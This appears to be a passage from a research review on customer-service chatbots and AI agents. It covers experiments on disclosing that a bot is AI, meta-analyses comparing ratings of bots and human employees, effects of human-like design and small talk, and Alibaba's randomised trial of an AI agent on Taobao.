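The most useful evidence would be what happened to the borrowers afterwards. Because the company assigned the calls at random, it could compare everyone who received the undisclosed call with everyone who heard the early notice, including those who didn't buy. The groups differ mainly in the extra loans that the undisclosed bot sold. If the extra borrowers repaid on time and paid less than they would have elsewhere, the early notice led similar customers to miss a good loan, which would support the prejudice reading. More missed payments, early cancellations or complaints in the undisclosed group would count against it.

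Researchers could also tell buyers the truth and let them reconsider. Luo's trial already had a group that was told after deciding. If the sales in that group include only customers who still wanted the loan after the notice, few of them withdrew on the spot, which supports prejudice, or at least indifference, as the explanation. But withdrawing a minute after saying yes is awkward, so a fairer test would give customers a few days and a way to cancel without speaking to anyone.

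*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) shows how such a test can work. In this online experiment, participants chose a product and then decided whether to keep it or take cash. Afterwards, the researchers told them which products were sponsored and let them change that decision. In the group that had shopped through a search page with sponsored products, the share keeping the product fell by only 1.2 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. The same design could be used for loans, but the result does not carry over to them because participants learned about a hidden promotion rather than a hidden machine.

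It would also help to know which fact customers were reacting to. A notice at the start of a sales call may make them think that the caller is a machine, that it may know little, and that the company designed it to sell. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) separates some of these. One group saw a label saying that the chatbot was AI, another saw a notice that it was meant to persuade, and a third saw neither. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. The experiment can't show much about the label, because 98% of the people who saw neither notice already knew they were talking to a chatbot. On a sales call, the customer knows the purpose but may not know that the caller is a machine.

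Grabe and Lübke (2025), of the University of Cologne, registered a trial titled *Justification for AI Use*, in which a voice bot would call 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half would hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI is calling, for example that it can offer an earlier date. If that raised bookings, it would suggest that people object less to machines as such than to not seeing how they benefit from them. The registration lists no results. It says the standard introduction gives only the agent's name and the purpose of the call. If that introduction does not say the agent is an AI, the extra sentence would both disclose the bot and justify it, and the trial could not separate the two effects.

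### Customers who ask for help

Gnewuch and colleagues ran a field experiment with customers who had started the conversation themselves. Over two weeks in February 2019, a multinational telecommunications company randomly assigned 8,966 chat customers to groups. The company introduced the service to all of them as "Lisa, an automated chatbot", but it had been hiding the fact that employees wrote some of the replies. When the program's confidence that it had understood a message was below 95%, it passed the message to an employee, who replied in the same window. Employees took part in 61% of the chats.

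The company told some customers at the start that a human colleague might read their message. It told others only when an employee stepped in, some at both points, and some not at all.

| Notice about employees | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat | Employee time per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 0.74 | 38 seconds |
| At the start | 8.8 | 1.03 | 53 seconds |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 54 seconds |
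| At both points | 8.9 | 1.26 | 63 seconds |

Customers who knew from the start that a person might be reading wrote longer and more grammatical messages. The program understood longer messages less well, so more of them went to staff, who sent 39% more replies per chat. In a follow-up online experiment, Gnewuch and colleagues traced the change in writing to a wish to make a good impression.

This explanation fits the notice at the start better than the later one, which told customers when an employee stepped in. The later notice raised the staff's work by almost as much but hardly lengthened the messages. It may have increased the workload in another way, perhaps by encouraging customers to keep asking questions once they had a person's attention.

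Chats lasted about a minute longer with either notice about the staff, but scores for how fully the company had solved the problem did not differ between groups. The notice at the start also made customers slightly more negative in tone and more likely to ask for an employee, though only about 3% of all chats contained such a request. The extra workload may be smaller today, since newer bots understand full sentences far better.

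The trial shows that customers with a problem to solve care whether a person or a bot is reading, at least enough to change how they write. It doesn't show how they would react to learning that an apparent employee was a bot, because the company never let them mistake the bot for an employee. The loan and freight trials tested that reaction, but only among people who had not asked for the call.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a randomised study of AI sales agents on real websites, involves visitors who came to the site themselves. But both agents in the comparison greeted visitors by saying they were AI, so the study can't measure the effect of disclosure.

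Willing (2025), in *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust*, reports that about 4% of people who call businesses abandon the call when a person answers, compared with nearly 25% when a disclosed AI does. The figures come from Answering Service Care, which sells call answering by people and so has an interest in a large gap. They compare a disclosed bot with a person rather than with the same bot undisclosed, and they don't come from an experiment. Some callers may have hung up because the bot worked badly. Many were also potential new customers of plumbers, estate agents and law firms, so they could call a competitor, unlike someone seeking a refund from their phone company.

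The missing trial has become harder to run in the European Union. *Selling in the Wild* notes that the EU's disclosure rules for AI systems that deal with people have applied since 2 August 2026, so a company there could hardly leave half its customers uninformed for research. It could still vary what it tells them. One group could hear only that the agent is a bot, and another could also hear what share of billing problems the bot solves and how long the wait is for an employee. Comparing how many in each group hang up, ask for a person or call again within a week would show whether customers who need help are reacting to the machine or to what they expect it to do.

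## Whether bots are judged worse than people, and whether seeming human helps

A company thinking of replacing employees with bots needs to know how the two compare, which most trials of disclosure don't test. Researchers have made that comparison hundreds of times. A meta-analysis combines such results by putting them on one scale and averaging them, with more weight on the more precise ones. On average, customers rate bots somewhat lower than human employees, but it is much less certain whether they also buy less from bots. Other experiments, which compare human-like bots with plainer ones, give companies little reason to make a bot seem as human as possible.

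### The size of the gap

Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 results from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms, including 261 results from 72 studies of chatbots. The average effect size (r) for chatbots was −0.122, where a negative value means customers responded less favourably to the machine than to a person.

The formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²) converts r into the gap between average scores, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of individual answers). Here d is about −0.25. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen customer served by a person would give a more favourable score than a randomly chosen customer served by a bot about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

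The average hides large differences between kinds of response:

| Response to chatbots compared with people | Results pooled | r | Approximate 95% range | How often the person's customer is more favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of the agent, such as trust or rapport | 38 | −0.237 | −0.33 to −0.14 | 63% |
| Judgments of the company, such as satisfaction | 93 | −0.060 | −0.11 to −0.01 | 53% |
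| Intentions towards the company | 60 | −0.087 | −0.17 to just below 0 | 55% |
| Behaviour towards the company | 7 | −0.059 | −0.28 to 0.16 | 53% |

Customers marked down the bot much more than the company that used it. They also rated chatbots as less competent (−0.132) and less warm (−0.054) than people. The difference in warmth could be due to chance, but the two estimates are too close to show that the competence gap is larger.

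The gap could exist simply because the bots performed worse. To account for this, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled only studies in which the machine and the person performed equally well. These covered many settings besides customer service, including games and teaching. People still rated the machines 0.46 standard deviations lower on competence and 0.35 lower on likeability. In service encounters, the likeability gap was 0.59. Yet people were about as satisfied with the interaction as when they dealt with a person. So people still show some algorithm aversion when they judge the agent, but it does not clearly carry over to their opinions of the service.

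Part of the measured gap may come from asking people to imagine an encounter. Zhou and colleagues found that participants who read a description of a machine rated it far lower than a person on qualities such as rapport, empathy and concern for the customer (a gap of 0.71), but they found no clear difference when participants dealt with a machine in real time. Only five studies used descriptions, and they may have asked about different qualities from the other twelve. The result still matters for the larger meta-analysis, because participants had a real interaction in only about 30% of its studies.

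### From opinions to purchases

Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of machines but still choose and buy from them as they would from people. If that is right, companies can largely ignore the lower ratings. For chatbots, though, the claim rests on the seven results in the last row of the table, from 4,814 people.

The seven results average close to zero, but the range around that average is very wide, from an r of −0.28 to 0.16. Suppose that half of all customers buy. An r of −0.28 would then mean that 64% of those served by a person buy, compared with 36% of those served by a bot. An r of 0.16 would mean 42% and 58%. The results are compatible with either, so they can't rule out a large loss of sales from using bots. The researchers treat a machine as equivalent to a person if r is no lower than −0.1. The average for behaviour meets that standard, but much of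 the range around it is below −0.1.

With robots and algorithms included, the 24 results on behaviour towards the company average −0.014, with a range of roughly −0.12 to 0.09. That would make a large average loss unlikely. However, an overall average would normally lie between the separate estimates for robots (−0.077), chatbots (−0.059) and algorithms (−0.160), and −0.014 is closer to zero than all three. The figure must depend heavily on how the statistical model weights a few very different studies.

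Gelbrich and colleagues also did not record whether customers knew they were dealing with a machine, though they recorded many other features of each study, including whether the bot had a name and whether the news was bad. In the loan trial by Luo and colleagues, disclosure made such a large difference that an average over the disclosed and undisclosed calls would not describe either group.

Zhou and colleagues have firmer evidence about some kinds of behaviour. In 18 studies, people relied on a machine or took risks with it about as readily as with a person, with a fairly narrow range around that result (−0.16 to 0.12 standard deviations). They also did equally well at their tasks with either. But they were considerably less generous towards machines (a gap of 0.65), for example sharing less money in economic games. This fits the debt collection trial by Choi and colleagues, in which fewer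 borrowers promised a bot that they would pay. People may accept a refund from a machine as happily as from an employee and still feel less obliged to it. If so, a company would lose more by using bots to ask customers for favours than to help them.

Most of the same team has since updated the data in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026), which extended the search from June 2023 to November 2025 and pooled 1,191 results. The update left out behaviour, so it does not settle the question about purchases. The gaps in opinion hardly changed. Across all types of machine, the gap was −0.178 for judgments of the agent, compared with −0.193 before, and −0.079 for judgments of the company, compared with −0.074.

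The new database contains 354 studies, only 27 more than the old one, so even a sharp improvement in the latest studies would barely change the average. Bots built on language models are still a small part of the pooled evidence. The result therefore does not prove that better technology has failed to improve customers' opinions.

### What narrows the gap

Because the studies differ in many ways, Gelbrich and colleagues could test which features go with a larger or smaller gap. Their model predicts the following values of r for chatbots when everything else about a study is average:

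| Condition | Predicted r |
|---|---|
| Average chatbot study | −0.100 |
| More recent study | −0.039 |
| Bot has a name | −0.010 |
| Bot looks little like a human | −0.005 |
| Task depends heavily on language | 0.002 |
| Outcome is bad for the customer | 0.074 |
| Situation is embarrassing | 0.281 |

The gap almost disappears for bots with a name, while the coefficient implies an r of about −0.20 for bots without one. The researchers reason that a name gives customers a way to address the bot and makes conversation easier.

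Raters scored how human each bot looked, from one to nine. Customers judged bots less favourably than people, and the gap widened as the score rose to about six, then shrank somewhat for the most realistic figures. Customers seem to respond best to a plain icon and worst to a cartoonish or stylised character. The researchers cite Microsoft's Clippy, the animated paper clip that offered help in Office, as an example of what to avoid. For robots, however, a more human look helped.

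The result for bad news is consistent with what Mozafari and colleagues found when they revealed after a failure that Leon was a chatbot. Gelbrich and colleagues suggest that people take a refusal less personally from a machine because they assume it applies the same procedure to everyone. The advantage is largest in embarrassing situations, which fits the experiments by Jin and colleagues, but the estimate is imprecise.

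The researchers had predicted that chatbots would do worse the more a task called for understanding emotions, but they found no clear sign of this. *When customers know it's AI* reported that people found a language model's sympathy inauthentic, so whether the bot claims to share a customer's emotion may matter more than whether the situation is emotional.

All of these are comparisons between studies, not experiments. Researchers who gave their bot a name may also have built a better bot or run their study later. The main chatbot model does not adjust for publication year, which the researchers had to test separately because it overlapped too much with other features. Some of the benefit they attribute to names could therefore come from newer technology. The model also leaves about two-thirds of the variation between results unexplained.

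Miederer and colleagues add that the gap depends on what customers stand to lose. When a task could hurt someone's self-esteem, as private tutoring can, people considered the machine as competent as a person. When customers could lose face in front of bystanders, the gap in perceived competence was about three times as large (−0.418, compared with −0.141 without that risk). The proposed reason is that people fumble with an unfamiliar machine when others are watching and then blame the machine. That would be a problem for a check-in robot in a hotel lobby, but not for a phone company's chatbot that a customer uses alone at home.

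### Angry customers and a bot called Jamie

The best-known evidence against human-like bots concerns anger. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues first analysed 461,689 chats from 2016 and 2017 between a telecommunications company's customers and its bot. The bot was shown as a cartoon of a young woman, with a name and a page listing her likes and dislikes. Every customer saw the same character, so the researchers measured how human it seemed to each of them by counting how often the customer typed its name. They measured anger by the share of angry words.

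Among customers who used angry words, those who addressed the bot by name gave lower ratings. Using the name made no difference among the other customers. The pattern only just reached statistical significance, and customers had rated only 7.5% of the chats. Typing the name is also weak evidence that a customer thinks of the bot as human, since an exasperated customer might do it sarcastically.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment, with 197 participants in the final analysis. Everyone imagined having bought a camera that arrived broken and could not be replaced before a trip. In the angry version, the company had also delivered the camera late, left them on hold and passed them from one employee to another. Participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and referred to itself as "I". At the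 end, the bot told them an employee would be in touch, so the problem was neither solved nor clearly unsolved.

| Scenario | Automated Customer Service Center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 2.58 stars | 2.09 stars |
| Neutral | 3.16 stars | 3.44 stars |
| Sad (separate experiment) | 1.90 stars | 2.53 stars |

Angry participants rated Jamie, the human-like bot, about half a star lower than the plain system. Sad participants clearly preferred Jamie, and the difference in the neutral scenario could be due to chance. Crolic and colleagues argue that angry people punish a human-like bot for falling short of the expectations it raises because anger, unlike sadness, makes them look for someone to blame.

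In a pretest, other participants rated the anger they would feel at 5.46 out of seven in the neutral scenario and 6.06 in the angry one, so the experiment compares annoyed customers with very annoyed ones. If any anger were enough to make human-likeness harmful, it should have hurt Jamie in both scenarios.

In a later experiment in the series, Jamie's kind of human-likeness lowered angry customers' opinion of the company, but not when the bot solved the problem. In another, the effect disappeared after the researchers lowered people's expectations of the human-like bot. Crolic and colleagues recommend that companies do the same, and they cite the messaging company Slack, whose chatbot introduced itself with the words "I am not a human. Just a bot, a simple bot". Such an introduction lowers expectations by telling customers they are dealing with a machine, so a company worried about angry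 customers has a commercial reason to be open with them.

In *Automated social presence in artificial agents*, Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues (2026) pooled 165 studies. Consistent with the evidence above, customers who felt they were in the company of another social being were more satisfied, but the association was weaker in emotionally charged encounters. Such encounters are common because many people contact customer service when something has gone wrong.

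### Small talk, hesitation and delay

Language models have made it easy to give a bot social skills as well as a face. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward*, Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) tested small talk, such as an AI sales representative commenting on the weather or asking how the customer's day is going. Participants read a dialogue with or without the small talk. It lowered satisfaction from 5.79 to 4.91 in the first experiment (386 people) and from 5.90 to 5.27 in the second (387 people).

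Participants in the second experiment rated how awkward the exchange felt, and the average rose from 2.05 without small talk to 3.35 with it. The researchers' explanation is that people expect to get something done when they approach a machine, so a question about their day interrupts that task. Earlier research found that small talk between customers and employees tends to be welcome. However, none of the four experiments included a human employee who made the same remarks, so they don't show whether people would have found those remarks less awkward from a person.

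In a third experiment, participants earned ten points, which they believed were worth money, and could give any number of them to the AI representative to support its development. Those who had read small talk gave 5.40 points on average, and the others gave 6.03. If small talk had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The drop was 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.62 and 0.47 for satisfaction, so here too the effect on something like behaviour was smaller than the effect on ratings.

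The topic of small talk also mattered. Satisfaction averaged 4.92 when an online coffee machine shop's AI asked how the customer likes their coffee, and 3.69 when it brought up the flu season. Dharmaputri and colleagues conclude that companies should keep small talk relevant to the purchase. But a question about coffee preferences is close to being part of the sale, and the reported comparison is only between the two topics, so it doesn't show whether relevant small talk is better than none.

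Hesitation fillers such as "um" have had mixed effects. In the freight trial by Xu and colleagues, they made truck drivers more willing to take a load, but Gelbrich and colleagues cite research in which a chatbot's fillers reduced people's intention to buy from for-profit companies. The medium may explain the difference, since "um" is natural in speech but deliberate in a written message.

Some companies also slow a bot's replies so that it seems to be typing. There is little evidence on whether customers like this. Gelbrich and colleagues say that slower typing still needs to be tested, and they suspect that it would appeal only to customers who are not in a hurry. For customers who want a quick answer, a delay takes away some of the advantage that Castelo and colleagues found for much faster bots. It also removes a clue for customers who want to know what is answering, since instant replies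 had helped people recognise van der Goot and colleagues' Sara as a bot.

Most of these experiments end with a rating, but *Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2020) used a real transaction. A US clothing retailer used a bot to buy used clothes from customers, who described what they wanted to sell, received a cash offer and, if they accepted, printed a shipping label. The researchers randomly varied how human-like the bot was and compared how often customers completed the sale. However, customers who didn't complete it may have disliked the price rather than the bot.

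### Liking the manner and believing in a person

Other meta-analyses look much more favorable to human-likeness. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey*, Yanxia, Shijia and Yuyang (2023) pooled 82 samples and found that human-like chatbots improved customers' responses but had no effect on negative attitudes. Juquelier and colleagues found that a sense of social presence was strongly linked to satisfaction, engagement and loyalty.

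These results conflict less with the evidence against avatars and small talk than they seem to, because they concern a feeling of presence that customers report rather than features a company adds. Customers who get a quick refund may remember the bot as more personable, in which case good service produced the feeling. Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, asks whether and when the cues that designers add to text chatbots are effective, which is closer to the decision a company faces.

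Adding human-like cues does not reliably make a bot seem more human. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* reports that nonverbal cues alone made an agent seem less human-like, and that they helped only when combined with verbal cues or a human identity.

Gelbrich and colleagues' second objection is that a meta-analysis of bots alone has no human benchmark. Customers also respond better to employees who use their names. A feature that improves bots and people equally leaves the gap between them unchanged, so it would make a bot more pleasant but no better as a substitute for a person.

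Neither kind of meta-analysis separates enjoying a bot's manner from believing that a person is there. The Jamie experiment doesn't separate them either. Participants met either "The Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", and only the first introduction disclosed the automation, so disclosure varied along with the name and the face. Most participants probably realised that Jamie was a program, since they answered many of its questions from drop-down menus. With a fluent bot, the same two introductions could produce very different beliefs about whether a person was there.

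The benefit of a name also has two possible explanations. Customers may find a named bot easier to talk to, or some may mistake it for an employee and rate it as one. Labelling the bot "AI" would remove only the second benefit. The meta-analysis recorded whether bots had names but not whether customers believed they were human, so it can't show how much of the benefit a company would keep if it told customers they were talking to a bot.

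Miederer and colleagues offer some support for the first reading. They tested whether customers first see a machine as human-like and only then as warm and competent, or whether the three impressions arise separately. The second account fitted the data much better, which suggests that a bot can seem warm and competent without seeming human. The evidence is thin, because only five results linked human-likeness to warmth and four linked it to competence.

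Varying whether a chat partner is labelled as human or AI is a cleaner way to separate the effect of its manner from the effect of what people believe it is. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, did this with 492 people, who exchanged messages in a procedure designed to bring strangers closer together. The AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human, so its advantage depended on a false belief as well as on its manner.

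A friendly manner seems to keep more of its benefit after disclosure in business settings, as it did for De Cicco and colleagues' sociable bot and for the human-like voice that called truck drivers. People probably care more about whether they are talking to a person when the purpose is to get to know someone. Ruth wants a refund, and she can enjoy a friendly tone from software while getting it. But Emma's made-up story about a bill comforts Ruth only if Emma is a real person who had that bill.

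## Speed, resolution and ratings in deployed service systems

Many of the studies behind those averages used imagined encounters, but Alibaba's randomised trial of an AI agent on Taobao involved customers with real problems. The agent shortened conversations, and customers came back about the same issue roughly as often as before, but they rated the service clearly lower.

### An AI agent with a supervisor

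Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats from August 2024. For the first two weeks, workers answered every chat. From 15 to 31 August, one randomly chosen group supervised the agent on standardised chats and handled the rest themselves, while the other group carried on as before. The researchers compared the change in each group's results between the two halves of the month, so that lasting differences between workers would not affect the comparison.

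The agent works out the likely problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asks clarifying questions, and then follows the company's standard procedure. Workers follow the same procedures, so in principle a customer should get the same solution from the agent or a worker. One algorithm monitors each chat for signs of frustration in the customer's messages, and another checks whether the request has moved beyond what the agent can handle. Either algorithm can pass the chat to the supervising worker, who can also step in unprompted.

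Workers took over about 65% of the agent's chats, so the trial compares a worker with an agent backed by a worker.

### Shorter chats and lower ratings

Chats that the agent could take became about 15% shorter, and their average rating fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The change in the retrial rate was not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues give larger figures for duration because they read their coefficients as percentages. They modelled the natural logarithm of duration, so a coefficient *b* means a change of 100 × (e^*b* − 1) percent. The difference is minor for the overall coefficient of −0.168, which they report as a fall of 16.8%. It is larger for chats that the agent finished alone, where they report a fall of 64.6% but the coefficient of −0.646 means a fall of about 48%.

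Ratings averaged 3.57 but varied so widely (a standard deviation of 1.77) that most must have been at or near one or five. The 0.412 drop in ratings would result if about one rater in ten gave the lowest score instead of the highest.

A small increase in repeat contacts (retrials) seems more likely than none, although the change was not statistically significant in the daily analysis. The estimate there was a rise of 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five. The hourly analysis gave almost the same estimate, 2.5 points, but was precise enough for the increase to be statistically significant.

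Unsolved problems still can't explain most of the lower ratings. Even if an extra 2.5% of customers had failed to get a solution and all of them had given one star instead of five, the average would have fallen by only 0.1 points.

Customers with other problems may have gained slightly. In the chats that supervising workers still handled themselves, ratings rose by 0.091 points and conversations became about 2% shorter. These workers switched away to other customers less often, apparently because the agent had taken some of their load. The chats they handled made up 94% of the total, so this small gain offset the larger loss elsewhere, and the overall change in ratings could be due to chance. Alibaba extended the agent to all workers the day after the trial.

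Customers with routine payment problems got quicker answers from the agent but tended to like them less, while customers with unusual problems got a worker with a little more time. A company that looked only at its overall averages would miss this difference and see faster service with no drop in quality.

### When a worker takes over

To find out where the lower ratings came from, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how they ended. They paired each with a chat that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish. The two chats in each pair had similar customers, workers and types of problem, and the customers' first messages were similar in tone and urgency.

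| How the agent's chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Retrial rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | −0.858 |
| Technical escalation: the request was beyond the agent | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: the algorithm detected frustration or doubts | 9% | 50% longer | +6 points | −0.928 |
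| Human-initiated escalation: the worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |

At Taobao, technical escalation made chats longer, but the researchers detected no other harm to customers. A chat that would have taken eight minutes with a worker took a little under ten, and the customer was no less satisfied at the end. People with gatekeeper aversion try to avoid this delay, which was fairly short.

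The paper's appendix includes an example of a successful rescue. A customer who had paid 653 for a product received a refund of only 598 and asked why. The agent apologised, then said the refund had gone through and there was no problem with it. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. The customer thanked the worker twice.

Emotional escalations went badly on all three measures. Wang and colleagues think this was partly because workers gave up on customers they saw as beyond recovery. After an emotional escalation, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with about ten messages and about 57% after other kinds of escalation. They showed about as much empathy as in other escalations.

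Most of these differences are modest, however. Workers also accounted for a much smaller share of the exchanges, 43% compared with 60–65%, but mainly because the agent had already been talking for longer. They took part in nearly the same number of exchanges, about five. Pay may also have played a role. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled in full, but their pay for the agent's chats depended on volume, so helping an angry customer may have earned them little.

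The matching is also a problem because the paired chats were alike only at the start. In every emotional escalation the customer later showed frustration or doubt, while in many of the chats paired with them the customer stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have become frustrated with a worker too, so the drop of 0.928 points overstates the harm the agent did. It also doesn't measure how well workers calm customers whom the workers themselves have annoyed.

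Customers fared better when workers stepped in on their own initiative, which they usually did earlier in the chat. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention keeps frustration from building up. That is plausible, but workers chose which chats to enter and may have picked those they thought they could still resolve. To test the effect of timing, Alibaba would have to randomize how soon the algorithm hands over a chat.

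### Why the agent scored lower when it worked alone

The most puzzling result is that ratings fell by 0.858 points in chats the agent finished alone, even though these chats took about half as long as similar chats with a worker and customers were no more likely to return. Weighted by their share of the total, these chats account for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop in ratings.

The selection of chats should have favoured the agent. If neither an algorithm nor a worker triggered an intervention, the chat had probably gone smoothly, whereas some of the workers' chats in the comparison must have run into trouble. This makes the agent's speed and retrial rate less impressive and its low ratings more striking. The chats the agent finished alone also covered a narrow range of problems. About 73% concerned payments, compared with about 7% of all Taobao's chats.

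Wang and colleagues think the cause is probably the agent's manner. Its customers got a solution about as often, so the researchers infer that they must have disliked something else, such as stiff or formulaic replies. The refund example fits this explanation, since the agent first answered a specific question with a general apology. But the researchers scored only the messages workers wrote after taking over, not the agent's own, so they never measured the difference in style that their explanation depends on.

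Customers may instead have noticed that they were dealing with a machine and given it lower ratings for that reason. Neither the paper nor its appendices report that Taobao told them, but some apparently wondered who or what was answering. The monitoring algorithm described in the main text checks for frustration or "doubts about the service encounter", and according to Appendix B, failed attempts by the agent can raise doubts about the "identity or competence of the service provider".

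Such doubts would be odd if the agent had been clearly labelled as a bot, although customers can overlook a label, as most of van der Goot and colleagues' participants did. Before the trial, Taobao customers also reached a worker only after a rule-based bot had failed to help them, so anyone used to that process would have expected a person at this point. Many customers probably didn't know the agent was a bot, but the paper doesn't establish this.

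Other results in the trial give some support to each explanation. In chats that the agent finished alone, the algorithm had not detected enough doubt to call a worker, yet ratings fell almost as far as after emotional escalations. If recognising a machine caused the drop, most of these customers must have recognised it without saying so. After technical escalations, ratings did not fall, although the agent had conducted about a third of the conversation, so contact with the agent was evidently not enough to lower a customer's score. A worker's friendlier manner at the end could have offset the agent's effect, but so could relief at reaching a person.

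In an earlier trial on the same platform, AI only suggested messages, which workers could send, edit or ignore. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions raised ratings without significantly changing retrials. AI-written text therefore does not in itself put customers off, at least when a worker decides what to send.

Shorter chats may also have lowered the ratings, even though customers say they want speed. A customer who gets a correct answer in half the usual time may feel that nobody looked into the matter, whether a person or a machine gave it.

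The ratings come from the 17% of customers who chose to give one. In the matched chats, the share was about 23% in the comparison for emotional escalations and about 16% in the comparison for chats that the agent finished alone. Response rates stayed similar between the two groups of workers, so a change in who responded is less likely to explain the overall drop in ratings.

The trial also shows how little ratings and retrial rates have to do with each other. The agent working alone matched a worker on retrials and was twice as fast, but its ratings were almost half a standard deviation lower. That difference is about four times the average gap in satisfaction with companies that Gelbrich and colleagues' pooled results imply for chatbots. A manager could defend replacing the workers or keeping them, depending on which measure of quality the company uses.

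### Replies that seem too fast

Chats in which a person was answering provide better evidence that suspicion matters. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied a company that gave 138 service employees AI-generated suggestions for their replies, in a year-long experiment covering more than 250,000 conversations. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, employees with the tool replied 22% faster and sent more messages. Their messages also scored higher for empathy, information and solutions, with the largest gain in empathy.

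The company switched the tool on for different employees at different times in 2021. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* show that neither an employee's experience nor their earlier speed predicted when they got the tool, which supports treating the timing as random. Customers' tone improved as soon as employees had the tool, and the improvement lasted.

Speed backfired when an employee took over from a bot that had failed to help the customer. If the employee replied very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to the bot. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that slower replies helped rebuild trust and improved customers' tone in these chats. A person was in fact helping them, so their reaction depended on who they believed was replying.

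However, these customers had just watched a bot fail, so if they thought it was still answering, they had good reason to expect another failure. Their reaction may have come from that expectation rather than from a dislike of machines. The same fast reply might have pleased a customer whose earlier bots had all worked.

This result is also less certain than the overall improvement. The researchers checked their main findings with a second method, better suited to employees getting the tool at different times. That method required combining all of an employee's chats on each day, so they could not use it to recheck the result for chats that followed a bot's failure.

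If the finding holds, companies could slow their employees down so that customers believe they are dealing with a person, but this would make customers wait. Companies could instead say plainly that an employee has taken over, which might restore trust without the wait. Telling customers may take up more staff time, however, as it did in Gnewuch and colleagues' telecommunications trial.

When customers complained again about the same issue, such as recurring delivery problems, employees with the tool replied quickly and sympathetically, but the customers' tone barely improved because the employees could not fix the underlying fault. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably more positive, since the tool helped employees find out why they were leaving and offer an alternative. Speed and sympathy seem to help most when the employee has something useful to offer.

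### What callers do when service is slow or poor

Customers rate service after a conversation, but they also reveal their preferences by hanging up or calling again. In *Understanding Customer Retrials in Call Centers*, Hu, Allon and Bassamboo used such behaviour to estimate how much callers care about speed and quality. All the callers were trying to reach human employees, so the estimates concern service in general, not reactions to machines.

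*New Research Identifies Service Frameworks to Improve Customer Service* (Luce, 2023) describes a study of records from a bank's contact centre. The centre had an unusual system that queued callers for three groups of employees in turn, each offering a different quality of service, so callers faced different combinations of waiting time and quality. The researchers modelled callers' decisions about whether to stay on the line and whether to call back later, and estimated the preferences that best explained their behaviour.

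Good service and quick answers both reduced repeat calls. Private customers were more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to speed than business customers. This agrees with surveys in which consumers rank resolution above speed, but it is a weaker result because it compares two kinds of customer and doesn't show that private customers care more about quality than about speed.

The difference was large enough to matter for staffing. By matching groups of employees to groups of callers, the bank could have raised the value customers got from the service, net of the cost of waiting, by up to 14.4% for business customers and 14.9% for private ones. These figures are model estimates, not measured results.

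Hu and colleagues also show how hard it is to count repeat calls. They looked for sudden increases in how often each person called, then worked out how many days each person's burst of calls usually lasted. This method correctly classified 82% of the calls for which the bank had recorded the request, and their main findings held among both correctly and wrongly classified calls. Even the two Taobao trials counted retrials over different periods, seven days for Wang and colleagues and three for Ni and colleagues, so retrial rates from different companies can't be compared directly.

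In a natural field experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, a large telecommunications company replaced its automated phone menu with a voice-based AI system. At first, callers spent longer with the machine and asked for a person more often. Both effects faded, but complaints fell and stayed lower.

The trial compares a newer machine with an older one, since these callers had already been dealing with a machine. It shows that people can become more content with automation as it improves, but it does not show that they like it as much as a person. For complex requests, complaints fell as callers gained experience with the system, but for simple ones even new users complained less. Complaints and requests for a person both rose when the system failed to recognise what a caller had said, much as frustration led to poor results at Taobao.

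### Results that companies report themselves

The Taobao agent is now more than two years old, and companies report better results from newer ones. In *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* ("Customers like AI's manner better than the human one"; Andersen, 2026), Rolf Njor Jensen, chief technology officer of the Nordic bank Lunar, says that 80% of customer sessions end without escalation to a person. He says 70% of those sessions receive the top score in the bank's own satisfaction measurements, a higher share than when people answered everything.

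The headline claim that customers now prefer the AI's manner rests on a comparison biased in the AI's favour. The AI's score covers only the sessions that it finished, while the earlier score covers every session that employees handled, including the difficult cases that the AI now passes on. The figure to compare with the earlier period is the share of all sessions, including escalated ones, that received the top score. That share would be 56% if none of the escalated sessions received the top score, and the true figure is probably higher. If customers do prefer the AI's manner, the problem that Wang and colleagues suspected at Taobao may already have a solution.

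A session can end without escalation and leave the problem unsolved, because some customers give up. Lunar's figures would be more informative if the bank also reported how many customers whose sessions ended without escalation came back within a week.

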